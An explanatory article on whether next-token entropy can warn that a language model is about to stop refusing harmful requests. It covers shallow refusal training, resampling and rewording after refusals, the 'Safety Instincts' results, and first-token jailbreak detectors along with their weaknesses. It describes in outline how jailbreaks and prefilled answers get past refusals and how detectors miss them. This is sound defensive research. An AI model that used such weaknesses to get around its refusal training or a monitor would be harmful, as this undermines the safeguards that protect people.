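# Whether the entropy of a language model's output shows that it has stopped refusing

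## Refusals, next-token distributions and entropy

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together form the next-token distribution. Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out this distribution is. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly over many tokens.

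Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. People often try again after a refusal, and some of them get the answer. A warning that a model is about to stop refusing would be useful, and entropy is an appealing candidate because whoever runs the model can compute it from numbers the model already produces, without using a second model to read the answer. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported that safety-trained models write refusals with low entropy and harmful answers with higher entropy, and took the gap as a sign that models "know" when to refuse. Whether the gap supports that interpretation depends on what entropy measures and on what counts as having stopped refusing.

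### From scores to a sampled answer

The last layer of the model gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens it. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) introduces temperature as a way of controlling entropy. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) computes the probabilities of four candidate tokens, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, at three temperatures. The last column adds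 the entropy of each row in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

The model, prompt and logits are the same in every row, yet entropy more than doubles from top to bottom. Comparing two entropies therefore means little unless both were computed at the same temperature.

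A decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it picks the first token in the example about 64% of the time and the fourth about 2%. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the next position, and this repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the earlier tokens. An unlikely token drawn near the start can change the rest of the answer.

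### Entropy at one position, over an answer, over meanings

The entropy of a distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four equally likely tokens give 1.39 nats. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the ceiling is about 10.8. The formula takes in the probabilities and ignores which tokens they belong to. Put 97 percent on "I", as in "I cannot help with that", or put it on "Sure", and the entropy comes out the same so long as the rest of the probability is spread in the same way. (The refusal margin, which compares the probability of refusing openings with that of complying ones, does depend on the tokens.)

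First-token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at the first position of the answer. It can be computed in one forward pass (one run of the prompt through the network), without generating any text.

Mean per-token entropy is the measure that Shen and colleagues use. They compute the entropy at each position of an answer and average over the answer's *T* tokens (here *T* is a length, not a temperature):

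$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Calculating the mean entropy of an answer requires generating the whole answer, because the distribution at position 50 depends on the 49 tokens before it. A second sample from the same prompt will usually give a different mean. Averaging also hides changes at the start of the answer. If the entropy of the first token rises from 0.17 to 1.39 nats in a 300-token answer and nothing else changes, the mean rises by 0.004 nats.

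Both measures count a choice between two phrasings of the same thought as uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that part in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers to a question, ten in the main experiments, and groups two answers together if each entails the other, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups. One version needs only the text of the answers, so it can be used with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. The grouping can go wrong. In one of their examples, it separated answers that gave a full date from an answer that gave only the year, and the score wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

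Suppose someone applies the same idea to refusals, with two groups, refusing and complying. Seven refusals and three compliances in ten samples give an entropy of 0.61 nats, as do three refusals and seven compliances. The entropy is zero whether all ten samples are refusals or all ten are compliances.

### A refusal is a matter of probability

Developers usually begin refusal training with a base model, which has already learned to predict text in general. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model harmful requests paired with written refusals and adjust its weights to make the tokens of those refusals more probable. In preference training, they compare or score whole answers and shift probability towards the preferred ones. Neither method adds a rule that blocks an answer. Shen and colleagues argue that refusals have low entropy because this training concentrates probability on a small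 set of refusal templates.

The wording of the refusals in the training data affects how concentrated the first-token distribution is. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers. One version opened with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and then gave reasons, while another gave only the reasons. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 2 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. The model trained with the stock opening had lower first-token entropy, both on harmful prompts and on harmless questions that look harmful. It also refused more of the harmless questions, answering 39 percent of one such set, compared with 71 percent for the model trained on reasons alone.

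If training only shifts probabilities, a model can refuse a request in one sample and answer the same request in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens. It tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label. At temperature 1, with only the seed varying, 13 to 24 percent did.

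The natural quantity to track is therefore the compliance probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given harmful request complies with it. Written out, it is a sum over all possible answers *y* to a prompt *x*:

$$c(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, J(x, y)$$

where *J* is 1 if the judge labels the answer as compliance and 0 otherwise. A model's "safety decision" about a request is best understood as this number. Nothing in it marks the point at which a refusal is lost. A model whose compliance probability on some request goes from 0.01 to 0.30 still refuses most of the time, and has given up a good deal.

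Larsen estimates the probability of compliance as the share of the 20 answers that comply, which is a rough estimate. If all 20 answers had come from one setting and all been refusals, the true probability could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Larsen also drew the answers at four different temperatures, and the probability depends partly on the temperature and the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, 32 percent of prompts changed label under one judge and 27 percent under another. Even with greedy decoding, which should give one fixed answer per prompt, 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed label. Larsen attributes these changes to small numerical differences on the hardware and to noise in the judging.

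### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Most refusals begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

Qi and colleagues then gave the base versions of the two models, which had had no refusal training, a refusing phrase to start their answers. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for the Llama base model, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for the Gemma base model. A model evidently needs no safety training to finish a refusal that has already begun, since ordinary text is full of refusals that continue as refusals.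 Training can therefore get most of its effect by changing the opening, and it seems to have done so. When they compared each trained model with its base model, position by position along harmful answers, the difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. They measured it with KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, and called the pattern shallow safety alignment. It is a weakness because once an answer had got past its opening without refusing, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

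Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, have since offered a reason why training mainly changes the opening of a refusal. Fine-tuning changes a model's logits, and this affects the softmax probabilities least when one token already has nearly all the probability. For a token with probability *p*, the derivative of *p* with respect to the token's own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so training on those later tokens changes the model little.

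Their proof assumes that the next token is nearly certain after some point in the answer, but real text is less predictable than that. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at values they describe as around 0.5, so they claim only a weaker version of the assumption. The probability rose in both refusals and harmful answers. This is a problem for mean per-token entropy, because most of the positions it averages over come after the opening, where the text becomes more predictable whether or not the model has refused.

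The diagnosis largely holds for newer models with ordinary refusal training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models as recent as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and found that refusal rates near 100 percent collapsed once a harmful answer was under way. Training aimed at later positions partly helped. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma model with such training returned to refusing in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version almost never did.

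Other training methods put the change elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that settles whether to answer. Its divergence from the untrained model spreads over the assessment and peaks near the deciding token. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports a divergence on safety prompts that stays high across positions. Shallowness therefore seems to result from the usual training method, and a measure that uses only the first token relies on the model having been trained that way.

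That assumption is even weaker for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before their answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled many responses to harmful requests from two such models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The great majority opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. First-token entropy in such a model could therefore be close to zero whether or not it eventually refuses. The first token can still strongly influence the answer. When the researchers made responses start with a single safety-related word, harmful answers on a standard test fell from 49 to 20 percent in the smaller model and from 37 to 4 percent in the larger.

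### Trying again

Repeated adversarial prompting means trying again after a refusal, and it takes three forms. In resampling, the user sends the identical prompt again and gets another draw from the same distribution over answers, with the same compliance probability. In rewording, the user changes the prompt, and the new prompt has its own distributions and compliance probability. In persisting, the user continues the same conversation, so each new answer depends on a longer text that includes the earlier refusals. Apart from numerical noise, only rewording and persisting can change the first-token distribution, and both do so by changing the model's input. A rise in entropy under either might reflect the changed text and have nothing to do with the refusal.

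Studies that test a warning score usually report its AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case (such as a complying answer) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect wrong factual answers, and its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

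Adversarial prompting can flatten a language model's next-token distribution, which raises its entropy. There is disagreement over whether a rise in entropy over repeated attempts shows that the model has also become more likely to comply. On one reading, entropy rises because probability is moving away from the trained refusal. On the other, it rises because the model is uncertain, has more ways to word the same reply, or is reading an unusual prompt, and any of these can happen while the model still refuses.

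## What a flatter distribution can mean

Suppose a model has only three ways to open its answer to a harmful request: "I cannot" with probability 0.90, "I'm sorry" with 0.05 and "Sure" with 0.05. The entropy of this distribution is 0.39 nats. If 0.30 of the probability moves from "I cannot" to "I'm sorry", the model still refuses 95 percent of the time but varies the wording more. If the 0.30 moves to "Sure" instead, the model complies 35 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. Entropy rises to 0.82 nats in both cases, because the three probabilities are the same numbers in a different order.

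An entropy of 0.82 nats could therefore come from a model that refuses as reliably as before or from one that now complies a third of the time. Splitting the entropy into two parts, one for the choice between refusing and complying and one for the choice of words, helps show where a rise comes from.

### Splitting the entropy

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory, requires a measure of uncertainty to split in this way. When a choice is made in two steps, the total uncertainty must equal the uncertainty of the first step plus that of the second, weighted by how often the second step arises. Shannon proved that only the entropy formula, up to a choice of unit, meets this condition and two milder ones. Small changes in the probabilities must change the uncertainty only slightly, and uncertainty must increase with the number of equally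 likely outcomes.

One can treat the choice of an opening as a two-step choice: refuse or comply, then pick the words. The model need not actually work in two steps. The split only requires that every opening belong to one branch, so that answers beginning with it either all refuse or all comply. If *p* is the compliance probability, the entropy over openings is

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{refuse}} + p\,H_{\text{comply}}$$

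where

$$h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The derivation is short. Let a refusing opening *i* make up a share $r_i$ of all refusals. Its overall probability is $(1-p)\,r_i$, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$-\ln[(1-p)\,r_i] = -\ln(1-p) - \ln r_i$$

Complying openings work the same way, with *p* in place of 1 − *p*. When we average over all openings, the logarithms of *p* and 1 − *p* become h(*p*), and the logarithms of the shares become the two wording terms.

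The term h(*p*) is the entropy of the decision and measures indecision. It is zero when the model always refuses or always complies, and it peaks at 0.69 nats when *p* is 0.5. $H_{\text{refuse}}$ is the entropy of the openings among refusals, and $H_{\text{comply}}$ is the same quantity among complying answers, so both measure variety of wording. In the three-opening example, h(*p*) accounts for 0.20 of the 0.82 nats when the probability moves to "I'm sorry", and for 0.65 when it moves to "Sure".

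Indecision between refusing and complying can contribute at most 0.69 nats, so a higher total must include some variety of wording. Wording can contribute much more. Twenty equally likely ways to refuse, for example, give 3.0 nats with no chance of compliance. A very low total is more informative. If it is 0.1 nats, h(*p*) can't be larger than 0.1, so the compliance probability must be below about 0.02 or above about 0.98, though entropy alone can't distinguish between the two.

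### A worked example

Let $H_{\text{refuse}}$ be 0.3 nats, which is the entropy when one opening accounts for about 91 percent of refusals and a second accounts for the rest. Let $H_{\text{comply}}$ be 1.5 nats, roughly the entropy of four or five equally likely openings. These hypothetical values represent a model with formulaic refusals and more varied compliance. In the last column of the table, $H_{\text{comply}}$ is 0.1 nats and everything else is the same.

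| Compliance probability | Decision entropy | Total if complying openings vary (1.5) | Total if complying openings are uniform (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.43 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.10 |

When the complying openings are varied, entropy rises from 0.30 nats at certain refusal to a peak of 1.76 near *p* = 0.77, then falls to 1.50 at certain compliance. The peak occurs where the odds of complying equal *e* raised to the wording entropy of compliance minus that of refusal (1.50 − 0.30 = 1.2), or about 3.3 to 1. Beyond that point, the entropy from the choice between refusing and complying falls faster than the entropy from wording rises. A model that complies 43 percent of the time therefore has about the same entropy, 1.50 nats,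 as one that always complies.

This is still a fairly good case for entropy as a warning. Entropy rises with the compliance probability over most of the range, and it rises fastest at the start, where a warning would be most useful. Going from no compliance to 5 percent adds 0.26 nats. But the calculation holds the two wording entropies fixed, and rewriting the prompt could change them. If $H_{\text{refuse}}$ went from 0.30 to 0.56 nats, the total would rise by the same 0.26 nats with the compliance probability still at zero.

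The example also depends on complying answers being more varied than refusals. That could fail if the model starts every helpful answer with the same phrase, or if the request dictates the format of the answer. In the last column of the table, certain compliance has an entropy of 0.10 nats, a third of the value for certain refusal. An operator who took low entropy as a sign of firm refusal would conclude that the model that always complies refuses most firmly. If the compliance probability rose steadily from zero over a series of prompts, entropy would rise to about 0.90 nats, start to fall just before compliance reached 50 percent, and drop below its starting value once compliance passed about 95 percent.

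### Indecision, settled compliance and looser refusals

A rise in entropy can mean that the model's output probability is now divided between refusing and complying, in which case the rise would be a warning. It can also mean that the model now reliably complies and has many ways to begin, as in the bottom entry of the table's third column. Or the model may be refusing as reliably as before, in more varied words.

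Removing the wording terms would solve only part of the problem. Semantic entropy with two groups, refusals and compliances, is exactly h(*p*). Its symmetry explains why seven refusals in ten samples gave the same value as three. It also has the same value for a fairly firm refusal (*p* = 0.1) and fairly firm compliance (*p* = 0.9). A detector that flags high values would miss a prompt that gets the model to comply every time, because its entropy would be zero.

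This may have happened in a project described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), in which AI agents tried to carry out research autonomously. The agents tested semantic entropy as a way to detect jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusal training, and it worked poorly. Their revised hypothesis was that it failed because more than 80 percent of the missed prompts had produced largely duplicate answers, which fell into one or two groups of meaning. Both firm compliance and firm refusal would produce that pattern. A hypothesis from an AI-run project is weak evidence, but it describes the failure that the symmetry of h(*p*) predicts.

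There is better evidence that refusals can become more varied with little change in compliance. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers at several temperatures to each of a set of harmful prompts that the open model Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding. The share of refusals that began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" fell from 75.8 percent at temperature 1 to 51.1 percent at temperature 2. More of them stated a principle or advised against the request, often without an explicit "I can't". Coherent answers that a panel of judge models did not count as refusals rose from 4.3 to 6.2 percent of all samples.

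The split can be applied to these figures. Howard and colleagues sorted the refusals into four forms. If non-refusals count as a fifth category, the entropy over categories rises by 0.37 nats between the two temperatures. Most of that rise, about 0.31 nats, comes from the wider spread of refusals over the four forms, and about 0.06 comes from the decision whether to refuse. The calculation is coarse because it pools over a thousand prompts and ignores differences of wording within each form, so it isn't the first-token entropy of any one prompt.

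Raising the temperature reduced coherent refusals more in some other models. On one test set, Qwen3.8-27B gave a coherent refusal in only 84 percent of samples at temperature 2 for prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. Some of the other samples were incoherent text. The higher temperature flattened the distribution in every model, but the share of refusals lost varied considerably.

### Averages over a finished answer

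Most of the positions averaged in a mean per-token entropy come after the opening, where uncertainty about whether to refuse adds little entropy. A refusal and a complying answer sampled from the same prompt have the same first-token entropy, because both first tokens are drawn from the same distribution. Any difference between their means has to come from positions after the first or from their lengths. At later positions, the model is usually continuing a refusal or a complying answer, and the entropy mostly measures how many ways there are to continue it.

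A made-up example shows how little the probability of complying affects an answer's mean entropy per token. Suppose the tokens after the first average 0.2 nats in a 50-token refusal and 0.6 nats in a 300-token complying answer. If the model complies 1 percent of the time, the worked example with varied complying openings gives a first-token entropy of 0.37 nats, and the mean is 0.20 nats for the refusal and 0.60 for the complying answer. If the model complies half the time, the first-token entropy is 1.59 nats and the means are 0.23 and 0.60. Raising the compliance probability fiftyfold therefore changes neither mean by more than 0.03 nats.

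The difference between the two answers is large throughout, so the mean could help sort finished answers into refusals and compliances. The gap that Shen and colleagues reported could arise in this way without any indecision. Averaging over many samples would make the overall mean depend on the compliance probability again, and in this example it would rise from 0.21 to 0.42 nats. But it would rise only because half the sampled answers now comply, and someone who has those answers can count the compliances directly.

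Shannon's rule for successive choices also limits how much the decision to refuse or comply can contribute. The entropy of the whole answer equals the sum of the per-token entropies over all positions, averaged over the answers the model might give. For a 300-token answer at 0.6 nats per token, the total is 180 nats. The decision accounts for at most 0.69 nats, less than half a percent of the total.

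### Where the two branches blur

The split assumed that an opening settles the outcome. Many first tokens don't. "I" can begin "I cannot help with that" or "I can help with that", and a measure that stops at the first token treats the two as one. Calculating the joint entropy of opening and outcome in either order gives a version of the split that allows for this:

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{refuse}} + p\,H_{\text{comply}} - U$$

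Here *U* is the average uncertainty about the outcome once the opening is known, and the two wording terms now describe the openings of answers that end up refusing or complying. If the opening always determines the outcome, *U* is zero and the equation reduces to the original one. If every answer starts with "I" and half of them comply, the decision entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 nats and *U* is also 0.69, but first-token entropy is zero and reflects none of that uncertainty.

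Looking at several words instead of one makes *U* smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Howard and colleagues collected 8,512 refusals that seven models produced under greedy decoding, and checked them with a detector that looks for known refusal phrases at the start of a response. The detector missed 715 of them in at least one run. Of those, 263 opened with a deflection such as "I understand you're looking for", and 188 opened by objecting to the request or its premise. An opening like "I understand" could lead to either a refusal or compliance.

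Refusals that started as compliance were much rarer. Of the 8,512, 31 began by agreeing or offering help and declined later, typically about 22 tokens in. All but two of these declined before giving any of the requested content. The answers were cut off at 128 tokens, so the study could not detect refusals that began after that point.

Partial compliance is harder to represent with *p*, which describes a choice between two outcomes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had another model label the responses. The labelling model classed 17 percent as full compliance, 4 percent as partial compliance and 77 percent as non-compliance. Safety filters blocked most of the remainder. The labels were based on what each response provided, because some responses announced a refusal and then gave the content, while others agreed to help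 and then withheld it. About a tenth of the non-compliant responses only implied a refusal.

Adding a third branch for partial answers would raise the maximum decision entropy from 0.69 to 1.10 nats. This works less well for models trained to give responses between refusal and full compliance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used by OpenAI for GPT-5, that penalises unsafe content according to its severity and rewards safe help. The resulting models redirect the user or give a partial answer without actionable content more often than models trained to refuse. For such a model, the value of *p* depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between refusal and compliance, and entropy could rise simply because there are more ways to help safely than to refuse.

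In reasoning models, how much the outcome varies depends on whether it is measured before or after the chain of thought is fixed. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five answers from each chain, in four open models. Once the chain was fixed, the outcome varied much less between answers, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it barely varied at all. On prompts where the outcome depended strongly on the chain, it became settled gradually in gpt-oss-20b, but often in the chain's first sentence in a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For one prompt, two nearly identical first sentences led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 in the Llama model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

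In a model like this, measuring entropy at the first token of the visible answer is no better than measuring it at the first token of the chain of thought, because the model has mostly decided whether to refuse by the time the visible answer begins. If the model complies with a prompt in half of the samples, entropy could still be low at the start of every visible answer, because each chain of thought has already settled whether the model will refuse or comply.

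## The view that high entropy marks a lost refusal

Refusal training trains a model heavily on a few ways to decline and very little on answering harmful requests. If a jailbreak prompt gets the model to answer anyway, the model has to produce text that its training made unlikely, and its probabilities should be spread over more possible words at each step. On this view, high entropy is a sign that the model has stopped refusing.

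The main evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested four open models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts. In every model, harmful answers had higher mean per-token entropy than safe ones.

| Model | Safe answers (nats) | Harmful answers (nats) | Gap (nats) | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 0.569 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.303 | 0.58 |
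| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.476 | 0.83 |

Raising *e* to the power of an entropy in nats gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce that entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, this number was 1.6 per position in safe answers and 3.2 in harmful ones. But entropy levels differ between models. Safe answers from Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.911 nats, not far below the 1.016 nats of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B, so an operator would need a separate threshold for each model.

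Safe answers started with low entropy and kept it, while harmful answers had higher and more variable entropy throughout. Shen and colleagues also used word lists to sort tokens into groups. Words that express refusal or risk, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", had the lowest entropy, and words that signal compliance had the highest. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the compliance list includes "create", "build" and "steps", which often appear where several other words would do as well, whereas "cannot" tends to appear inside a stock phrase.

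### Practised refusals and unfamiliar answers

To express the idea that refusals follow a few templates, Shen and colleagues treat the trained distribution over answers *o* to a harmful request *q* as a weighted mixture of templates *r*:

$$P(o \mid q) \approx \sum_{r} \alpha_r\, P(o \mid r)$$

A jailbreak prompt, they argue, sets these well-practised refusals against unfamiliar harmful text, and the conflict raises entropy.

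Most of the gap must come from models' unfamiliarity with writing harmful answers, which they have had little practice at, rather than from conflict. Conflict can add at most 0.69 nats, while even the smallest gap in the table comes to more than 100 nats over 300 tokens.

### How well entropy separates the answers

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how well an operator could separate harmful answers from safe ones by flagging every answer whose entropy exceeds a threshold. It is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of harmful answers flagged and the share of safe answers flagged. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.569, which could mean flagging 80 percent of harmful answers and 23 percent of safe ones. For Llama-3.2-3B it is 0.303, which could mean flagging 65 percent of harmful answers and 35 percent of safe ones.

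Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, it converts to an AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The values in the table give AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The true figures may be slightly higher, because the entropies evidently don't follow two such distributions. With a d of 1.02, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be only 0.39, well below the 0.569 that Shen and colleagues measured. Even so, a random harmful answer probably has lower entropy than a random safe one about a quarter of the time in the best case and about a third in the worst.

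The averages also pool answers to many prompts. Shen and colleagues' formula for the gap subtracts the entropy of a safe answer from that of a harmful answer to the same request, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports that comparison. Jailbreak prompts that succeed may differ from those that fail in length, wording or the kind of answer they ask for. Any of these differences could change the entropy of the answer, whether or not the model has stopped refusing.

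### Training a model to lower its own entropy

Shen and colleagues then used entropy to train models, and the results partly make up for the missing comparison. Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning, needs prompts but no labels on the answers. It works as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to a prompt at temperature 1.
2. The training program computes the mean per-token entropy of each answer. The reward is minus this number, so lower entropy earns more.
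3. The program subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from the original model restrain the changes.

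Suppose three of four answers are refusals, with mean entropies of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 nats, and the fourth answer complies and has a mean entropy of 1.4 nats. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The refusals get advantages of about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and the complying answer gets about −1.7. The update makes refusing more likely, although the calculation doesn't take into account which answers are refusals.

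Shen and colleagues trained each model for 30 steps on prompts from a safety dataset, then tested it against 20 kinds of jailbreak prompt. Their "defence success rate" is the share of answers that a judge labels safe. On two models they also tried other rewards.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, safe responses (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Low entropy | 99.1 | 98.7 |
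| High entropy | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Random | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Low perplexity | 98.7 | 97.6 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that entropy and refusal are connected. The method ranks each answer only against other answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't easily explain the result. Within the groups of four answers, low entropy must have accompanied safe answers often enough for the training to favour safe ones. Reversing the reward reversed the effect, but it also lowered scores in mathematics and coding, so part of the drop in safety may reflect worse answers in general. Random rewards made little difference, so the extra training alone can't be the cause.

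The low-perplexity result adds little independent support. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability of the tokens in an answer. When a model samples at temperature 1, the expected negative log-probability of the next token is the entropy at that position. Rewarding low perplexity is therefore nearly the same as rewarding low entropy.

### Does the training only favour stock refusals?

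The training could work even if entropy could not predict whether a refusal was about to fail. A stock refusal is predictable text, so in a group that also contains freer answers it will usually have the lowest mean entropy and therefore the highest reward. This would be true however likely the model was to comply, because a refusal's mean entropy hardly depends on the compliance probability. If all four answers refuse, or all four comply, the most predictable one gets the highest reward.

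The sample answers in the appendix fit this account. Shen and colleagues print six from a trained Llama-3.2-3B, and all six start with "I cannot" or "I can't" and then offer help with something else. The original models also gave safe answers to more than 80 percent of jailbreak prompts. Rewarding low entropy tends to concentrate probability on what a model already does most often, which in these models was refusing.

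A better test would use a model whose refusals vary and whose compliant answers are formulaic. If the reward still made such a model safer, low entropy would have to be related to refusal by something other than stock phrases. If stock phrases explain the effect, the same reward could make the model comply more often. The models that Kim and Kim trained to refuse by giving only reasons would be a good place to start. Shen and colleagues used four ordinary instruction-tuned models, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

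Favouring stock refusals should also lead a model to refuse when it shouldn't, and Shen and colleagues report some cases of this. With longer training, models occasionally refused harmless questions, and their scores on a mathematics test rose at first and then fell. Results were better balanced at 30 steps, with Llama-3.1-8B's score rising from 49.0 to 51.2 percent on one set of mathematics problems and from 59.1 to 61.0 on a coding test. A tenfold weaker penalty for moving away from the original model raised the safe-response rate to 99.7 percent, but lowered the score on a reasoning benchmark by 5.6 points and on the coding test by 3.7. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to refusal patterns. None of their capability benchmarks consists of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, where excessive refusal would be easiest to see.

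### Detecting an attack from the first five tokens

Mean per-token entropy can only be calculated once the answer is finished, but a warning is more useful before the model has written anything harmful. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, looked at the first token instead. The model usually had one or two likely first tokens for an ordinary prompt and more for a jailbreak prompt, so first-token entropy was higher for jailbreak prompts.

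Their detector uses more detail about the shape of the distribution than entropy does. It takes the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions. The resulting 250 numbers go to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples.

On Llama 2, the detector caught at least 99.75 percent of jailbreak prompts from each of two families and flagged at most 0.25 percent of ordinary prompts. On Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, it caught 79 to 99 percent of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the family, and flagged about 12 percent of ordinary ones. On GPT-4, where only the five most likely tokens at each position are visible, a version adapted to that limit caught 85 percent of 40 jailbreak prompts and flagged 9.5 percent of ordinary ones.

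Candogan and colleagues compared the detector with a filter for improbable text, with asking the model to judge its own answer, and with methods that alter a prompt several times and check how often the model refuses. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.99 on Llama 2 and 0.91 on Vicuna, while the best of the other methods scored 0.90 and 0.70. One of the methods that alter prompts also reached 0.99 on Llama 2 when it used a judge model instead of searching for refusal phrases, but it then needed 20 runs per prompt.

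Every jailbreak prompt in these tests had succeeded, and every other prompt was an ordinary question or instruction. The model therefore answered both groups, and the tests included no harmful requests that it refused. High accuracy shows that the output distribution differs between attacks and ordinary use, but the difference could come from either the attack's effect on refusal or the unusual text of the attack.

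Detectors trained on one kind of attack often failed to recognise others, which suggests that lost refusals don't all leave the same mark on the output. On Vicuna, a detector trained on one family caught 98.5 percent of that family but between 0 and 2.5 percent of each of four other sets. Detection carried over better between attacks built in similar ways, reaching 84 percent in one case. A detector trained without coding prompts also flagged 67.6 percent of harmless ones on Vicuna, though only 0.2 percent on Llama 2.

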